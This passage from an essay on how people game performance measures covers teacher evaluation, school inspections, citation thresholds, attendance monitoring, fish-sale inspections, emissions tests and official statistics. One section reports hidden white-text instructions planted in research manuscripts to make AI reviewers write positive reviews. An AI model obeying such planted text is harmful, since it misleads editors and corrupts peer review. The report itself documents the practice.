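That gain could be gaming, since it is a rise in the measure itself. The separate components of the measure help to check this. Among threatened teachers with test results, pupils' progress also improved. Outside observers recorded almost the same improvement in lessons as principals did, though neither estimate was precise. Ratings for contribution to the school, which principals could easily have inflated to protect a teacher, did not rise.

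The evidence is weaker for the top cutoff. Teachers in line for a permanent raise also improved their ratings, by about 0.24 SD, but only on the parts that people judged. The estimate shrank when Dee and Wyckoff looked only at teachers close to the cutoff. The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal reviewer of education research, found that the working paper gave too little information to rule out differences between the groups. The comparison also measures the effect of a threat or a reward within IMPACT, not the effect of having IMPACT.

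Data on pupils' achievement support at least part of the scheme. Melinda Adnot and colleagues reported in 2017 that when low-rated teachers left, achievement in the grades they had taught rose by 0.21 standard deviations in maths and 0.14 in reading.

The district later changed the formula, cutting the weight on pupils' test progress to 35%. It also created a "developing" category, which gave teachers two more years to improve. *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?* (Dee, James and Wyckoff, 2019) found that an immediate threat of dismissal still made teachers more likely to leave, and probably still improved the ratings of those who stayed. The more distant threat facing "developing" teachers led some to leave but had no effect on performance.

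Education Week (2017) reported that the district had also stopped using master educators by 2017 and left observation to principals. That removed the comparison Dee and Wyckoff had used to test for biased ratings. The Washington Informer quotes an anonymous teacher who accused a principal of marking down staff he disliked, and refers to a university study that found racial bias in the system. A single accusation proves little, but it is harder to check when no outsider has observed the same teacher. The district added anti-bias training for observers in 2021 and has published IMPACT guidebooks for 2026–27.

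### Why similar reforms elsewhere did so little

Between 2009 and 2017, 44 states also reformed teacher evaluation, many of them to win federal grants or exemptions. Most of the new systems combined lesson observations with measures of pupils' progress. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) used the states' different starting dates to estimate the effect on pupils' achievement. The average effect was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out gains as small as 0.015 standard deviations in maths and 0.009 in English. Results from NAEP, the low-stakes national test, were similar. States whose systems had more of the recommended features did no better.

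Teacher ratings in most states hardly separated weak teachers from the rest. Kraft and Gilmour (2017), in *Revisiting The Widget Effect*, collected ratings from 24 states and found that in the median state only about 3% of teachers were rated below "proficient". The share rated above "proficient" varied from 6% in Georgia to 62% in Tennessee, more than real differences in teaching could explain.

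In one large urban district, Kraft and Gilmour also asked principals and other raters what they really thought of their staff.

| Share of teachers below "proficient" | 2012–13 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' own opinion | 27.1% | 19.1% |
| Raters' prediction of the ratings they would give | 23.6% | 13.0% |
| Ratings they gave | 6.6% | 6.3% |

The recorded ratings clearly did not match the raters' opinions, which could themselves be wrong. Of 24 principals interviewed, 14 said they lacked the time to give low ratings, since each one required them to write an improvement plan and make extra visits. One principal rated a weak teacher proficient in return for the teacher's agreement to leave. Another avoided low ratings because the district might send a worse replacement. Halfway through the year, when less depended on the result, raters gave twice as many teachers a "needs improvement"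 rating as they did at the end. Some of those teachers may have improved, but the interviews suggest that the higher stakes of the final rating mattered more.

In this district, the principals who judged did most of the gaming. Like the New York teachers who gave an extra mark to pupils just below the pass line, they raised scores for people they had to face the next day.

A rough calculation shows that Washington's results are compatible with the national average. Suppose that a teacher who is one SD better raises pupils' scores by 0.15 SD, and that ratings measure this perfectly. If a threatened teacher's rating improves by 0.27 SD, that teacher's pupils then gain about 0.04 SD. If 15% of teachers are under threat, roughly the share rated below "effective" in Washington in 2011–12, the average pupil gains 0.006 SD. If only 3% are, the gain is 0.001 SD. Either gain would be too small for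 the national study to detect.

Washington probably gained more from replacing teachers than from frightening them. Those who left in 2011 had averaged 255 points, and the new recruits averaged 281. The district had also raised salaries substantially and had a good supply of applicants. Bleiberg and colleagues found that elsewhere the reforms made teachers less satisfied and less secure without raising their pay. They estimated gains of 0.09 SD in maths and 0.07 SD in English in six states and districts, including Washington, that a policy group had singled out as exemplary. But the group had chosen them partly for their good results, so these figures probably overstate the reforms' effects.

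### A bank's scorecard drifts back to finance

Many firms use a *balanced scorecard*, which measures things like customer satisfaction and staff development alongside financial results. Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer studied one at a large international retail bank in 2003. Supervisors used it to decide bonuses and could choose how much each measure counted.

As Martin summarises the results, supervisors gave financial measures the most weight, ignored some measures on the scorecard, considered factors that were not on it, and changed their criteria from one period to the next. They gave no extra weight to the non-financial measures that best predicted profits, although such measures are meant to give early warning of future profits. They favoured measures with targets, perhaps because these were easier to defend to a disappointed manager. Staff complained of favouritism,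 and the bank eventually replaced the scorecard with a formula based on revenue alone.

In the laboratory, people paid on several measures were less likely to mistake any one of them for the goal. The bank's scorecard included several measures, but one kind largely determined bonuses, so staff had little reason to attend to the others. The bank study does not show that branches performed worse under the scorecard than under the formula that replaced it. Scorecards have done somewhat better elsewhere. *Incentives and Managerial Experience in Multi-Task Teams* (Griffith and Neely, 2008) compared two divisions of a distribution firm, only one of which tied group pay to a scorecard. The scorecard-based pay had some effect on branch performance, mainly where managers were experienced.

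### School inspectors in England

England's school inspectorate, Ofsted, sends inspectors who do not work for the school and will not have to manage its staff afterwards. They arrive at short notice, watch lessons and publish their verdict. In a 2015 article, Iftikhar Hussain found that among schools with similar test results and intakes, pupils and parents gave better reports of those with better inspection grades, so the inspectors added information that the scores lacked.

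Hussain also estimated the effect of failing an inspection by comparing primary schools that failed in the autumn, months before the national tests in May, with schools that failed in June, after the tests. Hussain found that failing raised scores by roughly 0.1 SD. The weakest pupils gained most, some of the benefit lasted into secondary school, and there was no sign that schools had kept poor performers out of the tests. This suggests that an outside judgement with serious consequences led to better teaching.

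School inspectors do not always agree. Ofsted sent two inspectors separately to each of 24 schools, and they reached the same decision in 22, according to its 2017 report. But they were only deciding whether a school was still good or needed a fuller inspection, and they knew they were part of a test. Christian Bokhove, John Jerrim and Sam Sims later found modest differences in leniency between types of inspector, with Ofsted's own employees somewhat harsher than those it hired on contract.

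Until 2024 each Ofsted school inspection in England ended in one overall grade, from "outstanding" to "inadequate". In January 2023 Ruth Perry, a head teacher in Reading, took her own life after inspectors downgraded her school from the top grade to the bottom. A coroner later ruled that the inspection had contributed to her death. The government abolished the overall grade for state schools in September 2024. Since November 2025 inspectors have issued report cards that grade areas such as inclusion, achievement and leadership separately, on a five-point scale.

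Separate grades give the public more detail, and one doubtful judgement no longer decides how people see the whole school. However, inspectors must also make more fine distinctions in a single visit, which could make the grades less consistent. Hussain's results come from the older system, so they do not establish how the new one will perform.

### Citation counts in Italy and expert panels in Britain

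A 2010 law required Italian academics to obtain a national qualification before they could become professors. In the sciences, candidates first had to pass thresholds based on their publications and citations, and then a committee judged their work. Researchers can easily raise their citation counts by citing themselves or agreeing to cite one another.

Alberto Baccini, Giuseppe De Nicolao and Eugenio Petrovich looked for this in a 2019 article. They calculated what share of the citations to each country's papers came from the country itself, for a group of large research nations. Italy's share rose sharply after the reform, to the highest level of any European country in the group. International collaboration can also raise the figure, because a paper with authors in two countries counts for both, but Italy collaborated less than the others. A national trend still cannot show who changed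 their behaviour, or why.

Giovanni Abramo, Ciriaco Andrea D'Angelo and Leonardo Grilli followed more than 15,000 Italian professors. After adjusting for factors such as how many papers each had available to cite, they found that self-citation rates rose by an average of 9.5%. A professor whose own work had made up 20% of references would now be at about 22%. The practice seems to have been widespread but moderate. The committees did little to deter it, presumably because candidates who missed the thresholds never reached a committee. In 2025 the Italian government proposed abolishing the national qualification and leaving selection to universities, with minimum requirements for candidates.

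Britain distributes about £2 billion of research funding a year, largely on the judgement of expert panels that read universities' best work every six or seven years. Some panels may consult citation data, but only to inform their reading, so a university gains little by padding citations. Universities have gamed other parts of the assessment. In 2014 they could choose which researchers to enter, and they submitted about 52,000. The 2021 rules required them to include everyone with significant responsibility for research, and the number rose to about 76,000, but some universities first moved staff to teaching-only contracts.

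British panels have also given their top grade to a growing share of the work, from 17% in 2008 to 30% in 2014 and 41% in 2021. Better research, changes in the rules, better selection by universities and more lenient panels could all have contributed, and nobody has an independent measure of quality that would separate these causes. The next exercise, due in 2029, will keep the panels. Its organisers first proposed that research culture and environment count for 25% of the result, then reduced this to 20% after objections and a pause in 2025.

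### Instructions hidden in manuscripts

Some academics now use AI chatbots to help them review papers, even where journals or conferences forbid it. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that it had found hidden instructions to chatbots in 17 research manuscripts, mostly in computer science, from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were in white text or tiny type, which a person would miss but a chatbot would read. Some asked for a positive review only.

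One author called the instruction to praise the paper a trap for lazy reviewers. But an instruction to include an odd phrase in the review would have exposed them just as well, without also helping the author. Seventeen manuscripts is a tiny number, though a search for particular phrases would miss instructions worded differently. The report did not establish that any review had changed.

Expert judgement is hard to game partly because authors cannot predict how a particular reviewer will react. If many reviewers rely on the same few AI systems, authors can test a manuscript on those systems before submitting it, much as website owners can tailor pages to search engines.

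### When mixing helped, and what it cost

Most of these studies, like the Rwandan trial of combined pay, do not compare a mixed assessment with a single measure under the same stakes. The better results came from early IMPACT and English inspections, where at least some judges were outsiders and a bad verdict had consequences. Where supervisors judged their own staff and had to deal with the result, adding measures did little to make them rate more honestly.

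Even disinterested experts are inconsistent. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had two committees independently review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. Using more judges improves reliability. Andrew Ho and Thomas Kane found in 2013 that adding a second observer made ratings of teachers more reliable than having the same person watch a second lesson did. They also found that administrators scored their own teachers slightly higher than outsiders did but ranked them in much the same order.

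These assessments take a lot of labour. Bleiberg and colleagues put the cost of American teacher evaluation at about $2 billion a year, and cite an estimate that it takes up to 19 working days of administrators' time per school year. Britain's 2021 research assessment cost about £471 million, mostly in universities' staff time. The total was roughly 3% of the funding the assessment helped allocate. Most American districts could not afford outside observers and assigned the work to principals, who had the most to lose from giving an honest low rating.

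## Whether evaluations keep working over the years

Washington's schools stopped using outside lesson observers within eight years of introducing IMPACT. Evaluations often change like this after researchers stop studying them, and the people being judged adapt as they learn which rules are enforced. The audit trials in Gujarat and Indonesia were too short to show much of this. A few schemes have longer records, including two in the same Indian district that used very similar technology.

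### Two attendance schemes in Udaipur

Seva Mandir, a charity in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, runs village schools with one teacher each, so a school closes whenever its teacher stays away. In August 2003 the teachers were absent 44% of the time. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) describes an experiment in which the charity gave cameras to teachers at 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped the date and time on each picture. A day counted as worked if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' work and 50 rupees for each further day. Teachers at 56 comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

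*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes how the charity later tried something similar with government nurses. Nurses had to stamp a register three times a day with a tamper-resistant time clock. The charity monitored attendance at 33 single-nurse health centres on Mondays, when the district had told all nurses to stay at their centres. Another 39 centres served as a comparison. The health administration promised to cut the pay of nurses who missed more than half the monitored days in a month, and to suspend those who did so a second time.

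In both trials, researchers measured attendance separately through unannounced visits.

| Staff and period | Present, with monitoring | Present, comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers, first 30 months | 79% | 58% |
| Teachers, after four years | 72% | 61% |
| Nurses on monitored days, first six months | 59% | 30% |
| Nurses on monitored days, next eight months | 43% | 43% |

The nurses' scheme almost doubled attendance at first, but it had no effect about 16 months after it began. The cameras still had an effect after four years, though it had shrunk from 21 percentage points to 11.

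Few teachers cheated the cameras. The researchers had both photographs and an unannounced visit for 1,337 school days, and a teacher with valid photographs had left between photographs on only 4% of those days. Once at school, teachers were as likely to be teaching as those in the comparison schools, so they did not make up for coming in by doing less. After a year, their pupils scored 0.17 SD higher on tests.

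### Who could excuse an absence

As fewer nurses came to work, the official records showed more "exempt days", which nurses could claim for authorised work elsewhere, and more days when the time clock was out of order, but no rise in absence.

Some of the clocks looked as if they had been thrown at a wall. A nurse with a broken clock did not have to stamp the register until a monitor met her at the centre to repair the clock, so she had a reason to stay away. In September 2007 the charity began requiring nurses to hand in broken clocks at a nearby office.

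The exempt days were harder to deal with because they needed the cooperation of the nurses' supervisors. Banerjee and colleagues found that nurses were reporting more field work, such as surveys and immunisation, which nobody could easily check, but not more official meetings. The supervisors either invented these duties or accepted the nurses' word for them.

The head of the district came up with the scheme. The supervisors had not asked for it, but they had to face the nurses' complaints. Cancelling it openly would have been embarrassing, since it only required nurses to come to work half the time. Exemptions let the supervisors obey the order on paper. Patients put little pressure on them, and hardly any more patients came even while the nurses were attending.

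The charity, by contrast, employed the teachers itself and calculated their pay from the photographs. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India* stresses that the charity had this control over its schools. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that incentives quickly fail if supervisors have *any* discretion over them.

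The comparison cannot establish that much, because the schemes also differed in how they paid people. Teachers earned more for each extra day, while nurses lost nothing until they had missed half of their days. The teachers' scheme had an exception too. If a teacher's camera broke, the teacher still received credit for the day, and the charity sent somebody to replace the camera. Discretion seems most dangerous when the people who have it would rather not have the scheme.

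Job security is a less convincing explanation. The teachers had short contracts and many people wanted their jobs, whereas most nurses had permanent posts. But at health centres with two nurses, the scheme monitored the one on a yearly contract, and its effect eventually fell to zero there too.

### Fish sellers who learned the inspectors' habits

Fish sellers in Chile found ways around a new inspection scheme within a month. The country bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, each September while the fish reproduce. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) arranged for the fisheries service to inspect some groups of market stalls on the same days each week during the 2015 ban, and others on varying days. They also varied the number of visits. A seller caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. In some areas, the service instead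 sent letters, flyers and posters asking people not to buy hake.

Researchers posing as customers then tried to buy the fish. The table shows how much each approach reduced the share of stalls willing to sell it, compared with markets that had neither inspections nor the campaign.

| Approach | Reduction in stalls selling hake | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections on a predictable schedule | 6 percentage points | $13.11 |
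| Inspections on an unpredictable schedule | 19 points | $4.51 |
| Inspections once a week | 16 points | $4.13 |
| Inspections more than once a week | 7 points | $17.79 |
| Information for consumers | 13 points | $4.98 |

The difference between predictable and unpredictable inspections is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between frequent and infrequent ones could be. Predictable inspections could have no effect, so their cost per fish is very uncertain.

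Fish sellers move between markets during the week. Those who could predict the inspections tended to stop selling hake where the inspectors came and sell it elsewhere. Others hid the fish in a cooler, or laid it on ice and claimed it had been frozen since August, before the ban. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors were lenient about it. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding it or calling it frozen, and many sellers admitted to people posing as customers that the "frozen" fish was fresh.

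More frequent inspections may have worked less well because each visit also taught sellers what inspectors overlook. This would not justify permanently inspecting less often, because in Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, frequent visits again work better than infrequent ones once sellers have learned all they can. The trial covered only a month, so it gives better evidence of how fast sellers learn than of when they stop learning.

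Sellers did not hide or "freeze" their hake in areas that had only the consumer campaign, since this would not have won back customers who objected to buying it. The government expanded the campaign in 2016 and ran similar ones for three other species. Unpredictable inspections had cost slightly less per fish saved, but sellers might have found new ways around them. Consumers may also grow used to the posters, although a survey six months later suggested some of the campaign's effect had lasted.

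### Replacing a test that teachers have learned

An evaluator can also replace a measure once people have learned to game it. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor American school district that had switched commercial tests after 1986. In 1990 they gave the old test again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The scores below are for the median school, in grade equivalents, where 0.1 is about a month of schooling. The average for a third-grader at the time of year the district tested was 3.7.

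| Test and year | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Old test, 1986 | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| New test, 1987 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| New test, 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Old test given again, 1990 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Official maths scores fell in 1987 and had recovered by 1990, but the old test suggests that pupils in 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. The official scores probably fell and recovered because teachers had been preparing pupils for the old test and then began preparing them for the new one.

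The new test had been standardised more recently, against stronger pupils, which explains part of the fall in 1987. But this cannot explain the fall on the old test, which Koretz and colleagues scored in the same way both times. Low effort is also a poor explanation, because other pupils took a second version of the new test with nothing at stake, and their scores differed from their official results by no more than a month.

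*Source of Lake Wobegon*, which disputes that high stakes cause score inflation, objects that the study never identified the district or the tests. Without those names, outsiders cannot check the result. The researchers had promised confidentiality because districts feared the political consequences, and one district withdrew a few weeks before the testing. Reading scores never recovered on the new test, so coaching does not always restore the old level.

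English exams show a similar pattern on a larger scale. *An investigation into the ‘Sawtooth Effect’ in GCSE and AS/A level assessments* (2016), by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, examined more than 1,500 exam units after reforms in 2010 and 2011. The marks required for each grade rose fairly quickly for about three years and then more slowly. Ofqual estimated that this was equivalent to results improving by about 2% a year at first and 0.5% a year later. Examiners who compared pupils' scripts from different years found broadly the same pattern in most cases.

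Tes, an education magazine, explains that England links overall exam results to pupils' earlier attainment, so grades barely show the fall and recovery in performance when exams change. This is fair to the first pupils who take a new exam, but it makes grades a poor guide to whether pupils are learning more. Since 2017 a sample of 16-year-olds has therefore taken a separate National Reference Test with no consequences for them or their schools, much as Neal recommended.

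### Measures that stop separating good from bad

Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta made a more general claim in a 1994 article, that measures of performance tend to "run down" until they no longer distinguish good performers from bad. Van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, summarise four ways in which this happens:

- everybody improves, so hardly any poor performers remain to detect;
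- people learn to raise the measure without improving;
- organisations replace their weak performers, so the rest are more alike;
- people ignore the differences that the measure does show.

When scores bunch together, the scores alone do not show whether a measure has succeeded or people have learned to game it. If every hospital reports that 98% of patients leave within four hours, the figure no longer helps anyone choose between hospitals, but the target may have done exactly what the government wanted. Finding out which has happened takes an outside check, such as a survey of patients.

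A measure can also come to understate performance. Van Thiel and Leeuw cite a Dutch study in which the share of crimes solved fell although the police were arresting more offenders and more of them were being punished. The share fell partly because more people were committing offences in groups, which lowered the number of crimes solved per arrest. Meyer and Gupta's idea is useful for classifying such cases, but it does not predict how quickly a measure will deteriorate, or whether it must.

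### When good results raise the next target

Soviet planners kept many of their measures for decades but raised the targets. A factory that beat its target one year could expect a higher one the next, so a manager who could have produced 20% more than required might stop at 2%. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Joseph Berliner described it in a 1957 book based partly on interviews with people who had left the Soviet Union.

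Martin Weitzman modelled it in 1980. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of b for each unit above the target, and planners raise the next target by a share λ of whatever the factory produced above this one. An extra unit earns b now but makes later bonuses smaller. If r is the rate at which the manager discounts future income, the extra unit is really worth

b × r / (r + λ)

With a discount rate (r) of 10%, and half of any output above target added to the next target (λ = one half), the manager gains only a sixth of the stated bonus for producing more. Managers who expect to move soon care less about future targets, so they have more reason to produce.

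Unlike Atlanta's schools, which met rising targets by inventing results, the Soviet manager in this model holds back production and reports output truthfully, so an audit would find nothing wrong. The planners could keep the targets unchanged for several years, but they would have to resist raising them after seeing how much the factory could produce. In a 2011 laboratory experiment, Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval found that workers hid their ability from employers who could use it against them, but that competition for jobs or for workers almost eliminated this.

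### Car emissions in the laboratory and on the road

Official European tests of cars' fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions became less accurate as the stakes rose. For decades, carmakers ran these tests in a laboratory under a fixed procedure. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official figures with drivers' actual fuel use and found that real CO₂ emissions were about 9% above the official level for new cars in 2001 and about 42% above it in 2015. During that time, many countries began taxing cars by their official emissions, and the European Union introduced fines for carmakers whose new cars emitted too much on average.

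The average official emissions figure fell 29%, from about 170 grams per kilometre to 120. After adjusting for the gap, emissions fell only 8%, from about 185 grams to 170. Much of the difference came from choices the rules allowed or did not clearly forbid, such as testing at a favourable temperature or with specially prepared tyres.

Volkswagen's conduct was fraud, and it involved a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides. Software in its diesel cars detected official tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions in 2014 by driving cars with portable measuring equipment, and American regulators made the case public in September 2015. In 1998,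 seven makers of truck engines had already settled American charges that their engines ran more cleanly in tests than on the highway.

The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017, along with a road test for nitrogen oxides. This gave carmakers a reason to make their CO₂ results look worse, because future targets would be percentage cuts from the results of the new laboratory test. In 2018 the European Commission found that carmakers were declaring CO₂ values about 4.5% higher on average than they had measured. This was another example of the ratchet effect. The EU responded by basing the targets on measured values.

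The gap shrank but did not disappear. Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a device that records their fuel use. The Commission's first report on this data, in 2024, found that cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more CO₂ on the road than in the test (24% for petrol cars and 18% for diesels). The ICCT, using reports from German drivers, estimated that the gap under the new test had grown from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022. The two sources cover different cars, so their figures are hard to compare, but the rise in the ICCT's estimates suggests that carmakers are learning the new test as well.

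The official figures were much less accurate for plug-in hybrids, which can run on petrol or a charged battery. Those registered in 2021 emitted 3.5 times their official figure. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, calculated from the official data that the ratio had risen to almost five for cars registered in 2023. The main reason is that the official formula wrongly assumed drivers would use the battery for most of their journeys. The EU is lowering the assumed share of battery driving in stages, starting in 2025.

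Fines still depend on the laboratory figures, so carmakers have little reason to tamper with the fuel meters. That could change if the EU based fines on the meters' readings.

### Price indices and censuses

Campbell thought the cost-of-living index was relatively immune to distortion, although a lot of money depends on it. In the United States it now determines yearly increases in state pensions. Statistical offices employ price collectors who have no stake in the result. They also usually publish their methods, announce release dates well in advance and limit who can see the figures early. Britain also has a separate statistics regulator.

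These protections can fail when a government wants a particular number. In early 2007 Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index. Alberto Cavallo collected online supermarket prices and found that inflation from 2007 to 2011 was nearly three times the official rate. Lower official inflation reduced what the government owed on bonds linked to the index. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013, and a new government rebuilt the index in 2016.

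Population counts have a mixed record too. The American census now affects federal funding as well as seats in Congress. A follow-up survey estimated that the 2020 census had a net undercount of about 5% for Hispanic residents and 3% for black residents. These errors do not look like gaming, since the places where those residents live lose money and representation as a result. In Nigeria, where seats and revenue also depended on population, governments canceled the censuses of 1962 and 1973 after accusations that regions had inflated their numbers.

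President Trump put the American system under unusual pressure on 1 August 2025, when he dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the price index and the monthly employment figures. That morning the bureau had reported only 73,000 new jobs for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. Trump said without evidence that the figures were rigged. The revisions were large, but the bureau revises its estimates every month as late replies arrive from employers. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, said the commissioner does not see the numbers until the staff have finished them.

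The bureau's deputy commissioner took over, and the next report was no more favorable. It showed 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June's figure to a loss of 13,000. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau, then withdrew the nomination at the end of September. In January 2026 he chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist at the bureau.

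The August figures suggest that the staff's routines survived the dismissal, at least at first, but they don't show how a future commissioner will behave when about to publish bad news. Because it was short of staff, the bureau had also stopped collecting prices in a few cities in 2025 and was filling more gaps with prices from less similar goods or places. This can make a price index less accurate even when no one is trying to influence it.

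### What keeps a scheme working

Of the features that might make an evaluation last, only unpredictability has been tested directly in a randomised trial, which lasted a month. Unpredictable inspections worked because sellers could not tell when to hide the hake. They did less to stop sellers from falsely claiming that the fish was frozen, since inspectors tended to accept that claim whenever they came. Unannounced tests on ordinary roads would likewise have made Volkswagen's software of little use.

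Renewing an evaluation helps only temporarily. English teachers seem to need about three years to get used to a new exam, and American maths scores took no more than four to recover. Evaluators could replace tests more often, but the results would then partly reflect how quickly teachers adapt and would be hard to compare between years. Renewal also gives people a new baseline to influence, as the carmakers did.

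An evaluation is hard to sustain if those in charge of enforcement want it to fail. Inspection-game models explain why an evaluator might stop paying for audits that find nothing. In Udaipur, however, the charity kept monitoring the nurses, but the health administration stopped acting on what it found. A scheme is safer when the rules set the consequences automatically, as the teachers' pay formula did, or when whoever grants exceptions also suffers if attendance falls. The same reasoning supports making it hard for a president to dismiss a chief statistician over an unwelcome number.

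Publishing the number of exemptions might help, but only if someone with power over the supervisors objects to the exemptions. The charity sent the district's chief medical officer graphs showing that the nurses' exempt days were rising, but the exemptions continued.
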